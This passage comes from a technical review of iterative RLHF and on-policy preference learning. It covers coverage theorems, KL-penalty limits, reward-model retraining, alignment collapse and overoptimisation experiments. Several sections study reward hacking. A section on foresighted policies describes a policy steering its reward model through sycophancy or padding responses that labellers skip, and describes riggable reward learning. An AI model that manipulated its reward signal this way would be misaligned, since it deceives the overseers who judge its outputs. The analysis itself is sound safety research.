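Good coverage in this sense doesn't guarantee many informative pairs. In the A/B example with β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives B with probability 81/82 and the unlucky policy gives it with probability 1/82. Both policies have the same variance, so the unlucky policy covers the optimal one perfectly, but only 2.4% of its pairs are informative. Kim and colleagues account for this separately, using the smallest variance of any feature under the optimal policy. The number of labels required grows in proportion to the reciprocal of that variance. The reciprocal is 83 in the example and about 59,000 if β falls to 0.1.

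The constants in the proof are also very loose. For the A/B example at β = 0.25, the theorem requires more than a billion labels in the first round, although 50 labels from the reference policy would almost always identify the better type. The theorem is more useful for explaining how on-policy learning can speed up than for choosing a batch size.

Kim and colleagues also trained language models. For Reddit summaries, they ran on-policy DPO for five rounds on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. For comparison, they ran DPO for five passes over the pairs from the first round. The on-policy version improved substantially, while the fixed-data version levelled off early and then declined somewhat after its first pass. On a general chat task they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted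 for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. The on-policy runs received new labels in every round, while the fixed-data runs reused the same ones. Some of the on-policy advantage may come from having three or five times as many labels, whereas the theorem compares learners with the same number of labels.

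### Why greedy sampling can be enough

A greedy learner treats its current reward estimate as correct and adds no bonus for uncertainty. Its responses still vary, because the KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can give. The proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Kang both depend on this randomness.

In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the learner refits on all the labels collected so far. They measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall from the optimal policy's regularised objective over all rounds. They prove that regret after $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

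The proof starts from the fact that, if all estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times more or less likely than it was under the reference policy. If a reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the responses of any policy the learner might choose can therefore be larger by at most that factor. The regularised objective is also smooth around its maximum, so a reward error of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the objective by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In ordinary bandit problems, which have no KL penalty, the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the best achievable regret typically grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

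Kang obtains a stronger guarantee under a less demanding measure, which evaluates only the response that the reward model ranks highest rather than the whole policy. A developer might use this measure if the reward model were going to select among outputs. Total regret under this measure stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs, even when both responses come from the current policy.

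This result requires every reward function the learner might fit to score its best response above the runner-up by some minimum margin. A function that ranks the wrong response first then fits comparisons from the reference policy measurably worse than the true reward function does. With on-policy pairs, this difference in fit is at least $e^{-4B/\beta}$ times as large, where $B$ is the largest distance of any reward from the average. The chance that the learner ranks the wrong response first therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the sum of these chances over all future rounds is finite.

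Both theorems show that the KL penalty limits how bad coverage can become, but neither shows that coverage improves. Kang also proves a result for labels collected only from the reference policy, where the factor $e^{-4B/\beta}$ disappears. In Kang's analysis, sampling from the current policy is a disadvantage that enough labels overcome, whereas in the analysis by Kim and colleagues it produces the gain.

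The simulations used mild conditions. Wu and colleagues set β = 1 with six responses and found that greedy sampling had slightly more regret than methods with an uncertainty bonus. Kang used β between 1/3 and 1 and a reference policy that gave all six responses equal probability. In 200-round runs, the regret of the top choice fell almost to zero before round 100. Because every response was common at the start, Kang's simulations did not test the case Xie and colleagues describe.

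### The cost of a small β

The favourable guarantees all include factors that can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The table shows these factors for rewards of at most one point.

| Result | Factor | At β = 1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, regret | $e^{1/\beta}$ | 2.7 | 490 million |
| Kim and colleagues, worst-case coverage | $e^{2/\beta}$ | 7.4 | $2\times10^{17}$ |
| Kang, regret of the top choice | $e^{8/\beta}$ | 3,000 | $3\times10^{69}$ |

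These are upper limits, and the true values may be far below them, but they are large enough to allow the failure that Xie and colleagues constructed. In that example, a greedy learner loses at least 1/8 per round until it first samples the better response, so its regret grows linearly at first and logarithmically only afterwards. How long the linear phase lasts relative to the labelling budget determines which theorem describes what a developer will see.

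Kim and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. Even at 0.1, Wu and colleagues' factor is about 22,000, and at 0.01 it is about $10^{43}$. If a reward model's scores span several points, the exponent is several times larger still. Bai and colleagues had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, spread over many prompts. At realistic values of β, the favourable theorems therefore guarantee almost nothing about datasets of the size developers collect.

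Training can succeed even when the guarantee is empty, and Kim and colleagues saw large gains at β = 0.05 and 0.1. The worst case requires that the good response be rare under the reference policy and that labels on other responses reveal nothing about it. Xie and colleagues have in mind novel mathematical proofs, which a model is unlikely to write by chance. A clearer or better organised chat answer is different, because the reference policy probably produces partial versions of it often, and labels on those show what to improve.

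The very large probability ratios in the literature, such as the $e^{25}$ that Dong and colleagues reported between trained and starting models, can overstate how poor coverage is. If a policy makes each token, or word fragment, of a 500-token answer 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about $e^{24}$ times more probable. The starting model would almost never have sampled that exact text, but every feature that made it good may have been common in its responses. If the reward model learns those features, the relevant coverage is much better than the ratio suggests. But if the good response depends on something the starting model never does, coverage may be as poor as the ratio suggests.

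Benchmark averages cannot easily show whether sampling from the current policy narrows coverage or improves it. A rising win rate shows that the sampled pairs contained useful information, but the win rate could rise even if the policy had never tried a much better kind of response.

### When the reference policy moves

Wu and colleagues, Kang, and Kim and colleagues all tie every update to the original reference policy. According to *TPMM-DPO*, however, developers using iterative DPO typically take the policy from each round as the reference for the next.

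Resetting the reference makes the effects of reward accumulate. If each round fits the same reward perfectly, then after $K$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the policy that a single round would give with β divided by $K$. In the A/B example, a fixed reference leaves the odds of B at 81 to 1 in every round. With resets they go from 81 to 6,561 to 531,441. Five rounds at a moderate β = 0.1 amount to training at 0.02, so the limits in the greedy proofs weaken with every round. Kim and colleagues conclude that on-policy DPO should not use the previous policy as its reference, because the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

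They tested this prediction with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward scores and penalises distance from the previous round's policy. On the chat task, REBEL's win rate rose from 40.8% in the first round to 43.8% in the third, then fell to 43.6% in the fourth and 42.9% in the fifth. A corrected version subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds already built into the policy. Its win rate rose in every round and reached 44.1% in the fifth.

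The pattern matches the prediction, but a fall of 0.9 points is small, and the results table doesn't report variation between repeated runs. The REBEL runs also raised the penalty strength over the first three rounds and then held it constant, which makes the turning point harder to interpret. On-policy DPO ran for only three rounds on this task, and REBEL was still improving over those rounds too.

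Accumulation can also be an advantage. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses the same kind of update for tasks with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. Each reset makes correct responses more common in later batches. This helps when the original reference policy rarely produces correct responses, but it can't help if that policy never produces them.

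That advantage depends on the reward estimate being right, because resetting multiplies errors in the same way. Suppose the unlucky policy in the A/B example became the next reference before any new informative pair arrived. If the next fit repeated the old estimate, the odds against B would rise from 81:1 to 6,561:1. *TPMM-DPO* similarly notes that the effect of noisy labels on one policy carries over into the objective for the next.

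*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) is more favourable to resets. It presents iterative DPO, with the previous policy as reference, as moving steadily closer to an optimal policy. That target policy is proportional to $\exp(r^*)$, with no reference policy and no β. In the A/B example, it would give B 75% of the time. The simple update above doesn't settle there. Starting from an even split with β = 0.25, it passes 75% in the first round and ends up further from the target than it began. So the result cannot be a general assurance about resets at the small values of β that developers use.

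Some experimental evidence suggests that the starting point matters. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes repeated DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that had been given a trait such as misanthropy. When every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference, the trait did not grow stronger. But restarting resets the model's weights as well as the reference, so the experiment does not show whether the reference alone kept the trait from growing.

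### When the reward model cannot represent the truth

The favourable theorems also assume *realisability*, meaning that some setting of the model reproduces the true preferences exactly. The standard form of this assumption also requires labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wu and colleagues extend their result to preferences that don't come from any single score, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the learner's class of models must still contain the true pattern.

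Under realisability, one setting of the reward model is correct for all responses, and enough sufficiently varied labels will lead to it. Labels on common responses may not be enough to score rare ones correctly, but they never cause systematic errors on them. Without realisability, the best fit depends on which responses the policy produces. If the reward model can assign only one value to the clarifying questions discussed earlier, more labels will reduce the noise in that value without making it right for both vague and precise requests.

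Kim and colleagues assume that labels reflect the true preferences, and note that otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. If a labeller rewards length, better coverage helps the policy learn that bias sooner. The two language-model experiments used reward models as labellers, so the rising scores show fast progress towards responses those models score highly, with GPT models as the only outside check.

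## When does retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs make its errors worse?

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that, without realisability, retraining on the policy's outputs can reinforce the errors the policy exploits. The paper's experiments support a narrower claim. If the labels are accurate, retraining reduces the error on the labelled responses. Problems arise when the policy moves on to other overrated responses, or when the reward model loses accuracy on responses that have dropped out of its training data.

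### A game between the policy and the reward model

Gauthier and colleagues treat iterative RLHF as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The policy leads, because its responses determine the reward model's training data. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\omega$ for the reward model's. The follower's best reply $\omega^*(\theta)$ is the setting that best fits the labels on the policy's responses, so the leader's problem is

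$$\max_\theta F(\theta) = J(\theta, \omega^*(\theta)), \qquad \omega^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\omega L(\theta,\omega)$$

Here $J$ is the usual KL-penalised objective, and $L$ is the reward model's average loss on responses drawn from the policy.

A change in $\theta$ affects $F$ in two ways. It changes which responses the policy gives, and the labels on those responses then change the scores. The chain rule separates the two effects:

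$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \omega}\,\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

Standard algorithms follow only the first part, because they hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, make the steering term easier to interpret. They estimate how a model's fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more:

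$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\omega \ell(x,y;\omega^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary policy training with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\omega^*}(x,y) + \bar g \cdot I(x,y)$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $\omega$, averaged over the policy's responses. The added term is positive when training on response $y$ would raise the average score of the policy's current responses, and negative when training on $y$ would lower that average.

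If the reward model is trained on ratings with squared error, the influence of a response is proportional to the error in its score, $r - r^*$. If the reward model scored every response correctly, the steering term would be zero, so ignoring it in standard training would do no harm. The term matters when the reward model cannot fit all the labels at once.

### What standard training loses by ignoring the term

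The clarifying-question example gives a simple case. Suppose a question is worth 1 point on a vague request and −1 on a precise one, a direct answer is worth 0, and half of all requests are vague. The reward model can store only one value $w$ for clarifying questions, and people rate responses one at a time. If the policy asks with probability $q_v$ on vague requests and $q_p$ on precise ones, the best-fitting value is

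$$w = \frac{q_v - q_p}{q_v + q_p}$$

Standard training treats $w$ as fixed. If $w$ starts above zero, the policy asks more often on both kinds of request, and the next fit brings $w$ back down. If the reference policy asks equally often on both, $w$ returns to zero, and the policy never learns to treat them differently.

A policy that followed the full gradient would do better. Its average score after retraining is $w(q_v+q_p)/2$, which equals $(q_v-q_p)/2$, its true average value. Without the KL penalty, it would maximise this by asking when a request is vague and never when it is precise, even though the reward model still can't distinguish the two kinds of request.

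When a reward model is fit by least squares with a free constant, its errors average to zero over the training data. After retraining on the policy's responses, their average score therefore equals their average true value, and maximising one maximises the other. This requires accurate ratings, a reward model trained to convergence without a penalty on its parameters, and labelled responses that are representative of the ones being scored. If the model is trained on comparisons instead of ratings, the two averages match only approximately, because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces win rates rather than values.

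Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of standard training to reach this solution *alignment collapse*. In their account, the policy drifts towards low-quality responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses keeps the drift going.

### Foresighted policy optimization in two simulations

Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large model, so they replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the response itself. For squared error, the correction becomes

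$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\omega r(x,y)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. The correction penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones. It also requires the true value $r^*$, which a developer doesn't have. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from how much the score changed between two successive versions of the reward model. If an update lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

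In the simpler of two simulations, a response is a list of 50 numbers. True quality peaks at 10 when the three signal numbers equal 2 and the 47 noise numbers equal 0. The reward model can only compute a weighted sum of these numbers, and it starts with weights of about 1 on the signal and small random weights on the noise. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy's noise numbers grew and true quality fell. With FPO, the policy ended close to the ideal.

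Gauthier and colleagues also prove where standard training ends up in an idealised version where the policy fully optimises its score in every round. The policy's response always stays on the line set by the initial weights, because labels on that line never correct the weights in any other direction. The response settles past the best point on the line. With the simulation's settings and a typical draw of starting noise, true quality there is about 3.9. It would be only about 5.0 with no noise in the starting weights.

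The reward model's score for this final response is almost exactly right, but because the model is a weighted sum, it always gives a higher score to a longer step in the same direction, even past the peak, where true quality declines. More labels on the same response can't fix this, because the reward model already predicts those labels.

FPO's success in this simulation is less informative than it looks, because near the ideal response the policy was optimising something close to the true quality, $r^*$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the corrected reward is $r - 0.1\,(r - r^*)\,\|y\|^2$, which equals $r^*$ whenever $\|y\|^2 = 10$, and the ideal response has $\|y\|^2 = 12$.

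In the second simulation, responses have ten dimensions and the reward model is a neural network with two layers of 32 units. It trains on the 50 most recent responses, and five new ones arrive in each of 4,000 rounds. Under standard training, the policy improved at first, then drifted away from the optimum. With FPO, again using the true values, it reached the optimum, and the result held across five random seeds.

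Gauthier and colleagues then varied the set-up, but only for standard training. Enlarging the network to two layers of 256 units largely removed the collapse. Increasing the buffer from 1 response to 50 or 500 did not reliably help, but keeping the full history let standard training approach the optimum. A buffer of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, or 2.5% of the run, while the full history grows to 20,000 responses.

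They conclude that collapse is most likely when the reward model has too little capacity to represent true quality. However, the full-history run used the same small network, which evidently had enough capacity to guide the policy close to the optimum once it kept training on old responses. At least part of the collapse is therefore due to forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on data it no longer trains on. The larger network may have helped partly because it forgot less, but the experiment doesn't separate capacity from forgetting.

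### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt. Standard training chose the response with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned the policy on it. The two FPO versions added their correction to the score before choosing. A simulated labeller then compared the chosen response with one from a frozen copy of the starting model, and the reward model trained on the result.

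The researchers evaluated the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers without being told which policy wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
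| FPO with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

In the first row, FPO with true preferences had more information than standard training. It consulted the labeller about all eight candidates before choosing one, while standard training got a label only for the candidate it had already chosen. Some of FPO's advantage presumably comes from the extra judgements. A fairer test would give standard training the same judgements, for instance by training the reward model on all eight candidates.

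Lookahead FPO has no such advantage and is the version a developer could use. Its result is much weaker, with a lead of 41 answers out of 817. The reported p-value is 0.029 for a one-sided test, or about 0.057 for a two-sided one, and each method had a single training run. The estimate worked well, matching the direction of the true error for 92.7% of candidates.

The simulated labeller also makes the results hard to interpret. It chose whichever response had the higher per-token probability under a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. Correcting towards these "true preferences" therefore pulls the policy back towards text to which the starting model already assigned high probability, much as a KL penalty would. That pull alone might improve truthfulness, even if anticipating the reward model's updates contributes nothing. Gauthier and colleagues compared the three trained policies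 with each other but not with the starting model, so their test doesn't show whether standard training made the policy less truthful.

Some of the wins may also reflect caution. In the published examples, FPO with true preferences sometimes declines to answer, including on an easy question about the United Arab Emirates that the standard policy got right. The judge's instructions were to penalize confident falsehoods.

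Finally, the experiment trained only the reward model's last layer, so the model could only reweight a fixed set of features, and each update used only the four most recent pairs. Both choices resemble the conditions under which collapse appeared in the simulations. Developers usually train the whole reward model and keep at least some old data. In the simulations, either using a larger network or training on the full history removed most of the problem.

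### Reinforced errors and errors that reappear elsewhere

With accurate ratings and squared error, the effect of retraining on a single response is easy to calculate. A small training step of size $\eta$ on response $y$ changes the score of any response $y'$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(r(y) - r^*(y)\big)\;\nabla_\omega r(y') \cdot \nabla_\omega r(y)$$

When $y'$ is $y$, the product of gradients is a squared length and cannot be negative, so the score moves towards the truth. Retraining with accurate labels therefore does not reinforce an error on the response that people labelled.

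Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs can worsen its errors on other responses that share features with the labeled ones. For example, if labelers mark down clarifying questions on precise requests, the retrained model could wrongly lower its scores for clarifying questions on vague requests.

In an appendix, Gauthier and colleagues say that by the time the reward model has corrected an overrated region, the policy has already shifted into another that the reward model's data cover poorly. This differs from the claim in their abstract that feedback reinforces the exploited errors. If feedback reinforced errors, a developer would do better to stop retraining on the policy's outputs. If errors reappear elsewhere, retraining helps, but the developer must keep the earlier corrections and expect new exploits.

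An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) fits the second account. After a policy exploited a reward model for clinical conversations, researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from the exploits they found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. A policy trained against the new model still exploited it. Its score from that model kept rising, while its result on MindEval, a separate evaluation, rose and then fell. The exploits in the second run were mostly different from those in the first, so the new labels seem to have corrected the errors they addressed but left others that the policy could exploit.

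Corrections to a reward model may also work only for the policy that prompted them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work by McKinney and colleagues showing that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired reward functions mostly produced near-optimal new policies in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the one used during the repair. A developer who reuses a reward model from an earlier loop may therefore need to limit training to the range in which that model received corrections.

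### Why a stable loop can still be a bad one

A related field, *performative prediction*, studies models whose deployment changes the data they will later face. For instance, a traffic forecast changes which roads drivers choose. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the field in 2020. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains the field's central distinction. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

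In iterative RLHF, the reward model makes the predictions, and the policy trained against it produces the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), better known for its experiments on keeping old data, spells out this connection. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature, and if small changes in the model change the data only slightly. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

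$$\frac{\text{sensitivity of the data} \times \text{smoothness of the loss}}{\text{curvature of the loss}}$$

so the theorem guarantees convergence when this ratio is below one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* argues that the sensitivity condition generally fails when developers train the policy with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy.

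The KL penalty limits this sensitivity. In the earlier A/B example, a small change in the estimated gap changes the policy's probability of giving B by at most $1/(4\beta)$ times that change. This factor is 0.25 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 0.01. The condition may therefore hold with a strong penalty but fail at the values of β developers typically use.

The curvature condition can fail too. Gauthier and colleagues, whose derivation also assumes strong convexity, checked it at 81 points along one run of their neural-network simulation, and it failed at every one. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a version using $H^{-1}$ (average cosine similarity 0.956), so the approximation may be useful even where the theory doesn't apply.

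Newer results require weaker conditions for stability. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any online learning algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to performative stability, regardless of how the data respond to the model.

But a loop can be stable even when its policy is poor. In the 50-number simulation, the idealised loop settles where the reward model predicts the quality of the policy's response almost perfectly. Retraining leaves the reward model almost unchanged, and since its loss is close to zero, hardly any model could do better on its own data. By both definitions the reward model has almost nothing left to improve, yet the policy's response is worth 3.9 out of 10. A developer who checks only the reward model's accuracy on current outputs would miss the problem.

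### Letting the reward model lead

In the earlier *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) put the two players in the opposite order, with the reward designer as leader and the policy as follower. The designer chooses reward parameters, the policy optimises for them, and the designer then measures how well those parameters predict preferences between the resulting behaviours. They argue that the standard procedure ignores how the preference data depend on the policy, and derive the missing gradient terms. On simulated robotics tasks, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

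This order has a drawback when the goal is a good policy, because the designer can improve its predictions by changing which comparisons arise. In the A/B example with β = 0.25 and both responses drawn from the policy, only comparisons of A with B are predictable. A designer who maximised predictive accuracy would choose an estimated gap of about 0.34 instead of the true 1.1. The policy would then give B about 80% of the time instead of 99%. This keeps more of the predictable pairs, which are also the informative ones, in the data, but it gives users a worse policy.

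Solving either version exactly takes a lot of compute because the follower must train before each of the leader's steps. *SAIL* (2024) avoids this nested training by expressing the reward through the policy, as DPO does, which turns the two-level problem into a single objective. It achieved higher win rates than ordinary DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The original method had no convergence guarantee, and *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that SAIL's unregularised objective has the curvature needed for one only locally.

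### Would a foresighted policy correct the reward model or manipulate it?

Gauthier and colleagues give two accounts of the steering term that are hard to reconcile. They call a policy that optimises the full objective "naturally self-correcting", since it discounts scores that retraining will lower. But they also say that the term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them, and that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model this way. The objective permits both behaviours because it rewards the policy for high scores after retraining, whether or not the responses deserve them.

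*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents with this kind of objective, which learn a reward function while maximising it. It calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change, on average, which reward function it learns. Being *uninfluenceable* is a stricter standard than being unriggable, and requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change.

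Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever answer comes first. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses the reward rather than learning it when it asks the mother. This holds even if asking her lowers the reward for both careers by 1, since the child still gets 9 instead of 1.

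Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on versions of this problem in a small grid world. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed officially undecided and went for the money, for an expected 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct reward. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process earned 0.9. In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the agent asked the father because he was closer. That process is not riggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the average probability of "banker". But the experiment counted the mother's answer as correct, so the agent earned an average of 2.45 instead of the 5.0 it could have earned by asking her.

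Iterative RLHF is riggable in this sense whenever the policy's responses affect which reward model training produces. That alone does not make a foresighted policy harmful. In the clarifying-question example, the policy can change $w$, but it can gain from this only by asking questions where people want them. This safeguard depends on the labelled responses being representative.

Suppose instead that labellers skip very long responses. A foresighted policy could ask a question on every request and make its questions on precise requests so long that nobody rated them. The remaining labels would come from vague requests, so $w$ would stay at 1 and the policy's average score would be 1, although its true average value would be 0. A policy under standard training would gain nothing from the padding, because the training treats $w$ as fixed. It might still learn to exploit the reward model, but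 it would have no incentive to change what the reward model learns next.

FPO as Gauthier and colleagues implemented it mostly lacks this incentive as well. They replaced the average gradient with each response's own, which removed the credit a response would earn for raising other responses' scores and left only a correction for the error in its own score. Lookahead FPO is more exposed because it favours any response whose score has recently risen. If labellers share a bias, their labels will raise the scores of responses that appeal to it, and the correction will then favour those responses further.

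Armstrong and colleagues' proposed solution is for the agent to maximise the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. The closest equivalent in RLHF is a reward model trained only on comparisons of the reference policy's responses. The current policy cannot influence this reward model, but labels on the policy's new responses cannot correct the reward model either. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this trade-off, noting that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

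## What happens over several rounds of collection?

In most studies that track a reward model across rounds, its errors on the policy's responses shrink, especially if it trains on old labels as well as new ones. Over the same rounds, the policy's outputs tend to become more alike. It is less clear whether the labelled comparisons become more alike too, because few studies have measured this.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

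In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi replaced human labellers with a *gold reward model*, a larger reward model whose scores they treated as true quality. This let them see when a policy's apparent improvement differed from its real improvement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models used to train the policy had 70 million or 160 million.

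Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every design. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They set β to just 0.0001 so that policies could move far enough for overoptimisation to show clearly, and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

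In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the quality of policies that had restarted from the supervised model did not collapse at that distance, and the gap between the two reward models' scores had narrowed. Gains shrank after the third round for most designs, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

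| Design choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Every round, a fixed-size sample across rounds, or the latest round only | Keeping every round did best, and sampling did slightly better than the latest round only |
| Reward to optimise | The latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with 70M reward models, but some combinations came close to keeping all labels with 160M ones |
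| Starting policy for each round | The supervised model, the previous policy, or a point between older and newer weights | The supervised model did best, and the previous policy did worst |

The advantage of keeping every label may come more from the number of labels than from their age. In the fourth round, the reward model that kept everything trained on 4,000 pairs. The other two each trained on 1,000, so comparing them is a fairer test of old labels. Replacing most of the newest pairs with older ones made reward models slightly better, so an old pair was about as useful as a new one. The developer has already paid for the old labels, so keeping them adds only computing time.

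Wolf and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit with less computation by combining the reward models from all rounds so far. They tested averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, these methods did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the result of training on all the labels by the fourth round.

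The starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had overoptimised. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round under the same rule for sampling labels. Even when training restarts from the supervised model, the next round's pairs still come from the latest trained policy.

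Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy had concentrated its probability on so few responses that further training changed little. Such similar responses may also have given the labeller few informative pairs, so that the reward model never recovered either. Training a fresh policy on the reward model from a failed run would help to distinguish these explanations. If the fresh policy did well, the labels had repaired the reward model and only the old policy was stuck.

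They also tried a compromise, in which each round starts from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{final}}$$

Setting η = 1 is the same as continuing from the previous policy, and setting η = 0 restarts every round from the supervised model. With intermediate values, performance improved on average in every round, and improved more with the larger reward model, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, because it discards the previous round's progress and limits each policy to what one round of training can achieve.

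### Measuring errors that an average hides

A reward model can match the gold model's average score while misjudging the few responses that score highest, which are the ones that training favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because shifting or stretching every score leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

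$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\,k(a,a') + \operatorname{avg}\,k(b,b') - 2\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are scores from the trained reward model, $b$ and $b'$ are scores from the gold model, and $k$ measures the similarity of two scores, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The result is about zero if both models produce the same distribution of scores, because scores from different models are then as similar as scores from the same model. The result is higher if only one of the models produces a cluster of very high scores.

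During policy training, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose as the policy moved further from the supervised model. This happened in every round, but the rise was fastest in the first, so later reward models stayed reliable further from the supervised model.

A low MMD alone does not show that a reward model is accurate, because MMD does not account for which response received which score. Suppose the gold model gives three responses scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the trained model gives them 1, 0 and −1. The two sets of scores are identical, but the trained model has reversed the ranking. It is therefore best to read MMD alongside the gold scores of the resulting policies, which also improved over the rounds.

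The experiment favours repeated collection in one respect, because the gold model applies the same standard in every round, while people make mistakes, share biases and change their minds. The gold model's scores also don't cover good responses that no policy in the experiment produced.

### Rounds with human labels and changing users

The earliest evidence for collecting in rounds comes from the test described earlier, in which Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training. The policies did poorly, even though the total number of labels was unchanged, at 700 for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. The results were averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the games.

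The labels in this test came from a program that knew the true reward, so labellers' mistakes can't explain the result. The problem arose because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't contain. But these policies learned to move or play from scratch, and their behaviour changed far more during training than a fine-tuned language model's usually does. Later labels may therefore help language models less.

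Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence for chat assistants by comparing two preference datasets of equal size. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of early models' responses, and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the early models, best-of-n sampling and the online policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

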